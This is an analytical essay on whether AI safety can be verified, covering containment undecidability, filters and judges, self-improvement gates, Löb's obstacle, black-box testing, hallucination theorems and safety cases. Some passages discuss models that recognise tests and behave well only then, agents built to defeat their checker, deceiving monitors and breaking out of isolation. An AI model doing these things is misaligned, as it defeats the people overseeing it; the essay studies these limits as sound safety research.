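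A monitor has to recognise a harmful act before it takes effect. This is easy for one named operation and much harder for a series of messages that each look harmless, or for a recipe whose effects depend on who reads it. Monitoring for leaked secrets can fail even in theory. Pérez-Acle considers a rule that a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it has received. If the run with one secret has published an extra line, an observer cannot tell whether the run with the other secret has finished or is merely slow. He proves that no procedure can confirm every violation of this rule.

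### The reply from Cambridge

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, published by the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in February 2021, accepts the theorem but objects that engineers work with particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Anyone can predict what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers can also write code that is easier to verify.

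Alfonseca and colleagues rejected verification, arguing that it works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any algorithm and would take the state of the world as its input. But using such a language does not rule out verification. Programmers can express any algorithm in C, memory permitting, and the seL4 team proved that a kernel written in C was correct.

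Their better defence is to assume that a superintelligence can simulate any machine on any input. They argue that predicting this one system would then be as hard as predicting all programs. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and it is unclear whether a system that ran programs without regard to whether they would finish or help should count as superintelligent.

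CSER could have gone further, because even a system that runs any program whatsoever can be safe:

```
twelve(T, I):
    run T on I, hiding anything it prints
    output 12
```

Suppose a program counts as unsafe if it outputs 13. A program that can simulate any Turing machine but never outputs 13 is safe on every input, even though no algorithm can determine for every input whether it will ever output 12. A fixed universal program always has an undecidable halting problem, but whether it causes harm is undecidable only if its harmful actions depend on the results of its simulations. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Such a man could simulate a Turing machine by hand, but it does not follow that he would hurt someone if the machine halted.

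CSER is too optimistic when it claims in its reply that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Perhaps it does, but the Collatz loop is only five lines long and nobody has been able to prove that it always ends. CSER concedes that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice, and regards their unintended consequences as a great potential source of risk.

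### Agents that run code

Developers have since built AI systems that run a very wide range of programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, point out that today's AI agents combine a language model with a general-purpose computer. The model writes a program, the computer runs it, and the model uses the result to decide on the next step. Franco and Gershenson call an agent unsafe on an input if it ever asks the computer to run a dangerous program or one that computes the same function as a dangerous program.

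The main example is an agent that has a computer run a program p on the user's input and, if p finishes, has it run a dangerous program. If p is a harmless universal program, no algorithm can determine which inputs make the agent unsafe. Harm can therefore be undecidable even for one fixed agent whose workings are fully known. But this agent uses the same construction as haltharm, with the work divided between a model and a computer, and it is dangerous because its designer designed it to request a dangerous program.

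A more realistic agent runs whatever code its users supply. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can always tell whether a program computes the same function as a given dangerous one, so no algorithm can always tell whether an input makes this agent unsafe. The rejoinder to CSER is a good one in this case, because the seller of a general-purpose agent cannot choose what people will ask of it, and a monitor that has to classify programs before they run would have to solve the original problem.

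The developer can still be conservative by limiting the agent to a fixed list of approved tools, or by running its code on a computer with no connection to the outside. Franco and Gershenson regard lists and filters as "imperfect safety solutions", but if every tool on the list is harmless, the drawback is that the agent can do less. Isolation can also fail for ordinary reasons. Misconfiguration, not undecidability, caused the breaches during tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026.

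### Systems that nobody wrote line by line

CSER's advice to design transparent programs is hard to apply to neural networks, for reasons unrelated to the halting problem. The developers of a neural network cannot rewrite a line that makes a proof awkward, as the seL4 team could. They choose the network's structure, its training data and a measure of success. A training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, and nobody picks any of them for a reason that could go into a proof. The co-author Manuel Cebrian said in the Max Planck Society release that some machines already perform important tasks "without programmers fully understanding how they learned it".

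CSER's point that we choose particular programs is therefore only partly true of trained systems. Developers choose a training process, which determines the program. They may get a program that behaves well in every test but that nobody knows how to verify.

This weakens the Cambridge reply, but the original argument still fails. A trained network is one particular program, and a proof about it may exist even though nobody designed it to have one. The verifier Reluplex found such proofs for small networks built for aircraft. Nobody has proved that a large language model is harmless in any broad sense, or shown that no such proof exists. The undecidability of Harm is no reason to think that none exists.

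Developers can also avoid proving anything about the network itself by putting a small verified program between it and the world. The program would pass on only code that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. This guarantee would hold however the network worked, but it would be only as good as the specification. The program would also reject harmless code whenever the network failed to find a proof, so it would be another conservative checker.

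### What a defender can still claim

A defender of Alfonseca and colleagues can still say that no automatic test can pass every harmless program and stop every harmful one. A superintelligent tester would not help, as long as it is a computer. If a company claims to have such a test for arbitrary AI programs, a regulator can dismiss the claim without examining the test and ask which kinds of error it makes.

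Haider argues in a paper on AI containment that complete control is unattainable, defining it as full predictability of an AI's actions together with total adherence to safety requirements. Safety requires that adherence, but usually much less than full predictability. For example, nobody completely controls a good chess program by this definition, because its programmers cannot foresee its moves without running it, but they can still prove that it makes only legal moves.

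The defender could also deny that blocking a program is harmless. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. If withholding a medical answer counts as harm, a checker that rejects whatever it cannot settle is no longer safe by default. Pérez-Acle proves that if programs are required to answer every request eventually, no procedure can confirm all the programs that comply, and none can confirm all those that don't. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee that a program is both safe and helpful. However, this argument requires a broader definition of harm than the 2021 proof, in which harm is something the program does.

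Finally, a superintelligence might work against its checker. For any predictor that always gives an answer, Franco and Gershenson show how to construct an agent that the predictor gets wrong. Like flip, the agent consults the predictor about itself and then does the opposite. Such agents may be rare among ordinary programs, but their rarity offers little protection if an intelligent opponent can produce them on purpose. Against a sound checker, the opponent could only get harmless programs rejected this way. It would do better to look for a mistake in the definition of harm or in the model of the hardware, and the halting problem has no bearing on whether it would find one.

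## Systems that are finite, always halt, or rewrite themselves

No algorithm can sort all AI systems into safe and unsafe, but a developer can still try to build a safe one. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, recommend building systems that always stop. They assume we already have a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A model is aligned, in their sense, if the judge accepts its output on every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned.

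Melo and colleagues propose starting with components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. This gives unlimited systems that need no further checking, but developers have to choose the operations carefully. In the toy example, where a program is unsafe if it outputs 13, a program that adds the outputs of two safe programs can be unsafe, because 6 + 7 = 13, but one that doubles the output of a safe program is always safe, because 13 is odd.

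### A filter on every output

Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that works even if nobody understands the model:

```
filtered(i):
    o = model(i)
    if judge(i, o) is true:
        return o
    otherwise:
        return a fallback answer that the judge accepts
```

The judge accepts everything that this program returns, so the program is aligned by definition. It needs a model that always stops and a judge that accepts at least one answer to every input. If the model might run for ever, a developer can add a time limit and return the fallback answer when the time is up. So for any goal that a computable judge can express, some system meets the goal, and the claim that none can is false. That system may not be useful, since it will mostly return fallback answers if the judge rejects most of the model's answers.

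The larger problem is that the judge must capture what people want. A judge for "never output 13" takes one line of code, but nobody knows how to write one for "give good medical advice". Melo and colleagues accept that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. Developers can train a second model to judge outputs, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers, which block harmful ones. The filter then guarantees only that the classifier accepted the answer, and the classifier can be wrong.

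The judge's task can also be undecidable. If the model outputs a program, Rice's theorem rules out an exact judge of what that program does, so the judge has to be conservative and reject some acceptable programs.

### Halting is not enough

Melo and colleagues claim that once an autonomous system is certain to halt, its alignment and other properties become decidable. This is true if the system has finitely many possible inputs. A neural network with an input of L bits has 2ᴸ of them, so a checker can run the network on each one and ask the judge about the result. But the claim is false if inputs can be arbitrarily long. Take any program p and input x, and write:

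```
wait(n):
    run p on x for at most n steps
    if p has stopped by then:
        output 13
    otherwise:
        output 12
```

This program halts for every n, but it outputs 13 for some n exactly when p halts on x. A checker that could decide the safety of every program that always halts would therefore solve the halting problem.

A fixed limit on the number of steps does make safety decidable. A program that runs for at most a million steps on any input can read at most a million symbols, so there are finitely many cases to check. A language model writes one piece of text at a time until it produces an end marker, and developers cap the length in case the marker never comes. An AI agent calls the model repeatedly, so it may run forever even though each call ends. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps, which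 would in effect impose a fixed limit on the agent.

Checking every case is still usually impractical. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the count near 2⁸⁰, which a computer running 10¹⁸ steps a second would reach in two weeks. But eleven characters of ordinary text take 88 bits, so there are 2⁸⁸ possible prompts of that length alone. At one step per prompt, the same computer would need almost ten years to check them.

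Melo and colleagues also suggest a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any possible reward, which they say guarantees that the system will halt. The guarantee holds only if the system maximises reward minus penalty. They set out to address whether a trained system pursues the objective its developers specified, so they cannot assume that it does. A counter outside the model does not require this assumption.

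### Every finite configuration at once

A 2026 preprint on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle any kind of intellectual task, argues that restricting systems to finite machines does not help. It uses a theorem about finite structures that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A structure is a collection of objects with relations between them, such as people and who knows whom. A sentence of first-order logic can be true in some structures and false in others.

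Some sentences are true only in infinite structures. One example is "Every object is below some object, no object is below itself, and if a is below b and b is below c, then a is below c." It is true of the whole numbers if "below" means "less than". It is false in every finite structure, because repeatedly moving from an object to one above it would eventually lead back to an object already visited, which would then be below itself.

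Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can determine, for every first-order sentence, whether some finite structure makes it true. The proof uses a sentence that describes a table of a Turing machine's run. This sentence is similar to the formula in Cook and Levin's proofs about satisfiability, but it puts no limit on the number of steps. Any finite structure that makes it true contains the record of a run that stops, so such a structure exists exactly when the machine stops.

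The preprint treats each structure as a possible combination of hardware and surroundings, and each sentence as a safety requirement. It follows that no algorithm can determine, for every requirement, whether it holds in all finite configurations. An algorithm can find any violation by trying larger and larger configurations, but none can confirm every requirement that is never violated. The program wait is a simpler example. Anyone can check the finite case for each n, but no algorithm can settle all values of n at once for every p and x.

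A designer can usually do without such an algorithm. By the preprint's own account, an exhaustive search can settle safety for any particular finite configuration. A manufacturer could set a largest supported configuration, check the finitely many configurations up to that limit, and repeat the check before supporting a larger one. This may take far too long, but the problem is decidable. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe on machines of every size. For example, a program that doubles its input, and stops with an error message if it runs out of memory, never outputs 13, whatever the size of the machine.

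The preprint then argues that checking even a fixed configuration is intractable in the worst case. Its example is ordinary chess, but the hardness results for larger boards do not apply to the standard board. It also infers that checking some requirements would take exponential time if P ≠ PSPACE. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods, and a method could be slower than polynomial but still much faster than exponential. Checking that is hard in the worst case may still be manageable for a particular system, as it was for the aircraft networks.

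### Does lasting safety require a system to stop changing?

The preprint's main theorem concerns systems that rewrite themselves. An update here is an algorithm that turns any program into a new version. If two programs compute the same function, their new versions must also compute the same function as each other. Suppose programs that run forever on every input count as unsafe and stay unsafe after the update, and the update makes at least one safe program unsafe. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe.

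This follows from Rice's theorem. "The update leaves this program's status unchanged" is a semantic property. The program that always runs for ever has it, and the safe program that the update makes unsafe lacks it, so the property is undecidable.

The preprint draws the much stronger corollary that no algorithm can determine whether a system will be safe after its next update, even if we know that it is safe now. Lasting certification would then be possible only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing, which the preprint equates with a system that is no longer general.

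The corollary does not follow, and it is false. The following counterexample is this reference's own, so its steps appear in full. Let "safe" mean "always answers, with an even number", and let the update turn any program f into this program:

```
new_f(y):
    if f(0) = f(1):
        return f(y) + 2
    otherwise:
        return f(y) + 1
```

The update meets all the conditions of the theorem:

- What new_f computes depends only on what f computes.
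- If f runs for ever on every input, new_f waits for ever for f(0). Neither program ever answers, so both are unsafe.
- A program that doubles its input is safe. It returns 0 on input 0 and 2 on input 1, so the update adds 1 to every output and makes them all odd.

If the first version returns 0 on every input, its outputs on 0 and 1 agree. The next version therefore always returns 2, the one after that always returns 4, and the version after t updates always returns 2t. No two versions behave the same way, but every version is safe. Their safety follows by induction, because if one version returns a single even number on every input, so does the next.

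The corollary's claim about the next update is false here too. If we know that f is safe, we can run it on 0 and 1, and both runs will stop because safe programs always produce an output. The new version is safe exactly when the two outputs agree. The theorem's undecidability comes from programs that nobody knows to be safe.

A weaker version of the corollary is true. For some updates, no algorithm can tell which safe programs will stay safe. Suppose an update adds 1 to a program's output on n if the program outputs 0 on any input from 0 to n, and otherwise leaves the output unchanged. Take any p and x, and write a program that outputs 0 on n if p stops on x within n steps, and 2 if it does not. This program is safe, and stays safe after the update exactly when p never stops on x. An inspector who has to approve arbitrary programs under this update therefore cannot always succeed. But a developer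 who chooses both the program and the update can choose a pair for which there is a proof that the program stays safe.

The program in the counterexample is hardly general, since it returns the same number to everyone, but very capable systems can have the same kind of guarantee. Developers could put a model inside the filter with a time limit and let updates change anything about the model, but not the filter, the judge or the timer. Every future output would then pass the judge. The preprint acknowledges that restricting updates can avoid its theorem, but with some loss of capacity for self-improvement. The guarantee may be well worth that loss, though the judge still has to be good.

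The preprint also argues that having one AI supervise another leads to an endless chain, because each supervisor would need its own supervisor. This assumes that an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises and must rewrite itself. A proof checker is less general and does not rewrite itself, yet it can check proofs written by far more capable systems.

### Choosing which updates to accept

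A self-improving system needs some way to reject bad updates. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies a gate, a program that decides whether a proposed version should replace the current one. In the paper's simplest case, a program scores 1 if it stops on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that no gate can always answer and accept exactly the updates that raise the score. The proof uses a proposed version that, like flip, runs the gate on its own code and then does whatever makes the gate's decision wrong.

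Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem, but they add a less obvious one. Suppose the gate only has to find one improvement whenever the list of proposals contains any, instead of judging every proposal. This is still impossible in general, even if the gate can read the code of the program that makes the proposals. That program can propose one new version that scores 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, and fill the rest of the list with copies of the current version.

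Both results depend on programs that may run for any length of time. If the score counts only answers given within T steps, and the number of proposals is limited, the gate can try them all. A proposal can no longer defeat the gate by running it, because the gate takes more than T steps.

The time limit creates a different problem, which Moser and colleagues illustrate with a series of updates. For ten tasks, the series goes like this:

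| Updates accepted | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved too slowly | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow task fast but leaves the system unable to solve another. The gate registers an improvement every time, while the number of tasks the system can solve falls by half. This involves neither deception nor a program that refers to itself. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. Their series shows that such a decline is possible, but not how often it would occur in real systems.

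### A machine that demands a proof first

A gate can avoid accepting bad updates by requiring a proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-improving system that works this way. It starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its surroundings and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the system's initial code, what is known about its surroundings, and a utility function that measures success and accounts for the computing time used.

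The proof searcher looks for new code together with a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than leaving the system as it is. That alternative includes continuing to search, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting for a better change. When the searcher finds both, the system runs the new code, which may replace any part of the system, including the proof searcher.

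Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove to be one. Moser and colleagues show that, for their simple score, every gate that relies on a fixed, sound proof system misses infinitely many improvements. No algorithm can list all the true improvements, because that would require confirming every case in which the current program never outputs 1, including those in which it runs for ever. But an algorithm can list all the updates that such a gate accepts, so if the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to that list would give a complete list of improvements.

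Schmidhuber is too quick to dismiss this limit by arguing that if no proof of an improvement exists, "humans cannot do much either". Engineers adopt most improvements because tests support them, without proving anything. Nobody could currently prove that a newly trained language model will serve its users better than the last one, so a system that insisted on proof would probably reject most of the progress that AI developers make.

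A utility function, like any other specification, can also be too weak. If it omits some kind of harm, the machine may prove that an update is useful even though the update causes that harm.

### Löb's theorem

A system that relies on proofs faces a further difficulty when its new version will also rely on proofs. Let T be a theory such as Peano arithmetic or ZFC. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that, for any statement S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S. A consistent T therefore cannot prove, for every statement S, that if T proves S, then S is true.

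The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves S, then S", and add "not S" to T as a new axiom.
2. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove S, since otherwise S would be true.
3. If T does not prove S, adding "not S" to T cannot produce a contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent. "Not S" therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves S.

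In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle, a problem for an agent that wants to build a successor. Suppose that the agent acts only when it can prove in the theory T that an action is safe, and that its successor will follow the same rule. The successor may be more capable, so the agent cannot predict each action and has to reason in general terms. It knows that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe. To conclude that those actions really are safe, the agent needs T to prove, for every action, "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including the unsafe ones. An agent whose reasoning is sound therefore cannot give even an exact copy of itself general permission to do whatever T proves safe.

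The agent could build a successor that uses a weaker theory, one that T can prove sound. That successor would need an even weaker theory for its own successor, and so on, so each generation could prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid this loss. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that both are infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and none falls below a level of deductive power fixed at the start.

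The obstacle arises when an agent permits its successor's actions in advance. If the successor must instead submit a proof with each action, the agent can check that proof and reach the same conclusion itself, without assuming that everything T proves is true. The obstacle also does not arise for the system that adds 2 at every update. Its versions do not act on proofs, so a proof that they are all safe does not have to assume that any theory is sound. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* also mentions restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. A proof checker would be a natural part to protect.

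Other researchers have looked for forms of reasoning that avoid Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own reasoning. Many models in game theory and computer science use these logics, which typically assume that whatever an agent knows is true and that the agent knows this principle. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

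Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, an observation that *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits to Stuart Armstrong. The paper studies agents that follow updateless decision theory, which choose the action they would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. The paper shows that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its success depends only on its outward behaviour. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it and is equally good.

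Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has chosen everything in advance never has to trust its later decisions. In a more realistic version, the agent chooses one action at a time, which can lead it to work against itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and can't remember the first press when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red now and end up with $5.

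To prove that this second kind of agent does not prefer to modify itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that no such problems arise, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". They then try to replace this assumption with more detailed ones, and describe all their results as sketches. Even a complete theorem of this kind would show only that an agent has no reason to change itself, and it would apply equally to an agent with harmful goals.

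## What testing cannot certify, and whether language models must err

Nobody has a proof that a large language model is safe, so developers mostly rely on black-box testing, which checks only a system's outputs on chosen inputs. Such testing has a limit that does not depend on undecidability. Suppose a program never outputs 13, and a tester checks this by running it on a million inputs. A second program could give the same million outputs but output 13 on an input the tester did not try. The tester sees the same results for both programs and has to give both the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them.

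This is a proof by indistinguishability. The consensus theorem relies on the same idea, because a working computer cannot distinguish a crashed computer from a slow one. Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help, even with unlimited computing power, because the two programs give the same results at every stage and so lead the tester to the same choices.

A black-box tester who knows only a program's test results and must never pass an unsafe program has to reject every program, even one that always outputs 12. The Linux kernel's checker can pass programs because it reads their code. A black-box tester can also pass some programs if it knows what kind of programs they are. For example, if a tester knows that a program computes ax + b for some whole numbers a and b, the outputs on 0 and 1 determine both. If those outputs are 4 and 10, the program computes 6x + 4, which is always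 even, so two tests prove that it never outputs 13.

### What 10,000 successful tests show

Testing can support a weaker conclusion about how often a system fails. Suppose a system fails in a share p of the situations that arise in use, and a tester draws 10,000 situations independently from the same mix. The chance that the system passes all of them is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.0003. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 0.03% or more would pass all 10,000 tests at most one time in 20, not that this system has a 95% chance of being safe.

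A rate of 0.03% is about one failure in 3,300 uses. A system that people use a million times a day could fail nearly 300 times a day and still be consistent with the test results. The number of tests without a failure needed to rule out a given failure rate is about 3 divided by that rate, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million tests.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble actual use, which is often its weakest assumption. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's pre-deployment tests had missed these failures, and it paused access to the model. Attackers deliberately violate the assumption by looking for inputs that make the system fail, however rare those inputs are in ordinary use. A model might also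 recognise tests and behave well only during them. More tests of the same kind could not distinguish such a model from one that always behaves well.

### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where tractable means running in time polynomial in the number of the system's parameters. A procedure can have any two of these properties. An exact verifier such as Reluplex is sound and complete but can be very slow, a conservative checker can be sound and fast, and a checker that passes everything is complete and fast.

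Agarwal's "semantic barrier" is the claim that a sound and complete checker cannot be tractable. For ReLU networks, this relies on the NP-completeness of verifying them and on the assumption that P ≠ NP. For systems that can run any program, it follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models, which have limited input length and numerical precision, are not such systems. The claim about ReLU networks is too broad, because Agarwal makes it for every non-trivial property. One such property is that a network outputs a positive number when all its inputs are 0, and running the network once is enough to check this.

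The "statistical barrier" is that a sound and tractable checker cannot be complete, because it has time to try only finitely many inputs. The semantic barrier has the same conclusion, that no checker can be sound, tractable and complete. The statistical barrier would still add something if it held without assuming P ≠ NP, as Agarwal says it does.

Agarwal illustrates the argument with a system that has one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. Given a number x between 0 and 1, the system outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only on inputs above 0.04 and up to 0.06. A tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets only 1s from both systems, and so must reject both to be sure of never accepting a misaligned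 one.

A tester who knew the definition of alignment would try 0.05 instead. The aligned system outputs 1 there and the misaligned one outputs 0. This single test gives the right answer for every value of θ except 0.05, where the system is aligned but outputs 0. No finite number of tests can distinguish that system from all those with slightly larger thresholds. The exception disappears if the system instead outputs 1 when x is *at least* θ, which doesn't change the share of inputs on which it outputs 1.

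Agarwal also proves that n tests always leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide, and that a sound tester wrongly rejects the aligned systems in half of this gap. The proof puts the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems in the middle of the gap, after the tester has chosen the tests. In practice the tester would know the boundary beforehand and could test there.

The statistical barrier has a more serious problem. Agarwal defines a checker as a procedure that receives the system itself, but assumes in the proof that the checker uses only the system's outputs. A checker that reads the parameter can compare θ with 0.05, which makes it sound, complete and tractable in the example that is supposed to show that no checker can be all three.

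Extending the statistical barrier to checkers that read a network's parameters would be extremely hard. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could read a ReLU network's parameters and determine whether the network's output stays above a given limit for all of the infinitely many inputs in a range. Proving that no such algorithm exists would therefore prove that P ≠ NP.

Agarwal's experiment shows what reading the parameters can achieve. The experiment trained a small network, with two inputs and 32 ReLU nodes, to output at least 0.5 everywhere on a square. A sound verifier then bounded the output by following whole ranges of values through the network. It certified smaller squares covering up to 49% of the area, each containing infinitely many points, without testing them individually. It failed on larger squares. Agarwal presents this as the gap that the statistical barrier guarantees,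 but a slower method could settle the question exactly. Each ReLU node divides the square along at most one straight line, and 32 lines make at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest output is at a corner of one of the pieces, and a computer can check every corner.

Agarwal's argument therefore establishes a limit on black-box testing when the possible systems are varied enough. For checkers that read the parameters, only the known hardness results apply. Agarwal concludes that we could not know, even in principle, that an AI system is aligned, but the theorems do not show this for any particular system. Agarwal's own proof uses a program that always outputs 1 as an example of an aligned system, and we can see that this program is aligned without a general checker.

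### Must language models make things up?

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible statement that is false. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that nobody can eliminate such errors. They assume that each question has exactly one right answer, and that a model learns from example questions paired with their right answers. They say a model hallucinates if, however many examples it has seen, it answers at least one possible question wrongly.

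The proof is a diagonal argument. Take any model and number all possible questions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Define the right answer to question n to be different from every answer the model would give to it after seeing n or fewer examples. A model that has seen k examples is then wrong about question k and every later question.

The proof fixes the model first, then defines the right answers so that the model is wrong. If the model answers "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France, the proof may define the right answer as something else. The theorem shows that every model fails for some choice of right answers, which does not imply that every model fails on the right answers in our world. If a program can compute the right answers, that program is itself a model that never errs.

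Xu and colleagues argue that their "formal world" is part of the real one, and conclude that real models must therefore hallucinate. But being part of the real world does not make the answers in their proof the real answers. They also give more realistic examples, such as listing all 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones. A model that runs in polynomial time cannot finish this list for large n, but it can reply that it cannot. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem does not apply if the model also receives information about the truth from a source such as a database.

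The theorem also does not determine how often a model errs on the questions people ask. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that, for some set of right answers, every model errs on infinitely many questions. But they also prove that, whatever the right answers and the mix of questions people ask, one training method can make the probability of an error as small as desired, given enough correct examples.

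These results are compatible because infinitely many questions can have a very small total probability. Suppose people ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that is right about the first 20 questions and wrong about all the rest errs less than once per million questions on average.

The training method in the proof memorises the examples and returns an empty text for any question it has not seen. With enough examples, almost every question people are likely to ask will already have appeared. The number required can be enormous, since 26 letters and a space allow about 4 × 10²⁸ possible texts of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues do not recommend the method, and their theorem gives no reason to expect errors to become rare in practice. The theorem does show that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors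 people see, which must come from the data or the training method.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) use a statistical argument to bound the rate at which calibrated models hallucinate. A model is calibrated if, roughly, the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur. The bound concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. A model cannot work these out from other facts, so it can only learn them by seeing them.

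Suppose that a fifth of the birthdays mentioned in the training text appear there only once. A method that goes back to Turing's wartime work with I. J. Good uses this share to estimate that about a fifth of the birthdays mentioned in further text of the same kind would be new. A calibrated model must therefore give about that much probability to birthdays it has not seen. Because it cannot distinguish the true dates from the far more numerous false ones, most of this probability goes to false statements. About a fifth of the birthdays it produces will be wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. The bound does not apply in the same way to facts that appear often in the text or to facts that follow rules, such as sums.

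*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) explains why this matters mainly for base models, which are trained only to predict text. If such a model systematically gave too much or too little probability to the statements to which it assigns high probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training tends to make it calibrated. Later training can change this by teaching the model to answer "I don't know". An extreme example is a system that answers only from a table of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it predicts human writing poorly.

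Kalai and colleagues think that hallucinations persist after the later training partly because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a guess can only help. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a model with a probability p of being right expects p − 3(1 − p) points from guessing, which is positive only if p is above 75%. Rewarding abstention has a similar effect. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers on mathematics problems without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

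*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes too far in claiming that fundamental limits and flawed data "guarantee some baseline hallucination rate." The diagonal argument gives no rate, and the statistical bound assumes calibration, which a model can give up by declining to answer. But a model that always says "I don't know" is as useless as a checker that rejects every program, and the theorems do not determine how many questions a reliable model would have to decline.

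### Arguing that one system is safe enough

Before training or releasing a model, a developer has to judge from limited evidence whether it is safe enough. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power make this kind of judgment by writing a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI models should also be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

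In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some actions more than others. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The guidelines do not cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds for blocking them. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had since introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence that its models behave as intended.

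A safety case concerns one system in one setting, so the theorems about checkers do not rule it out. But an unsafe model might have passed the same tests, so the case also needs evidence besides test results. For example, a model with no internet connection cannot attack outside computers, even on inputs that nobody has tried. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and looks for weaknesses by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

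Combining several protections can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose harm occurs only if a model breaks out of its isolated environment and a monitor fails to notice. If each protection passes 3,000 suitable tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. If the failures are also independent, both protections fail less than once in a million attempts, which would take about three million tests to show directly. But independence is hard to justify when the same model is working against both protections. A model skilled enough to break out may also be skilled enough to deceive the monitor, so both could fail far more often than they would if the failures were independent.

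## Proofs that a safety goal itself cannot be reached

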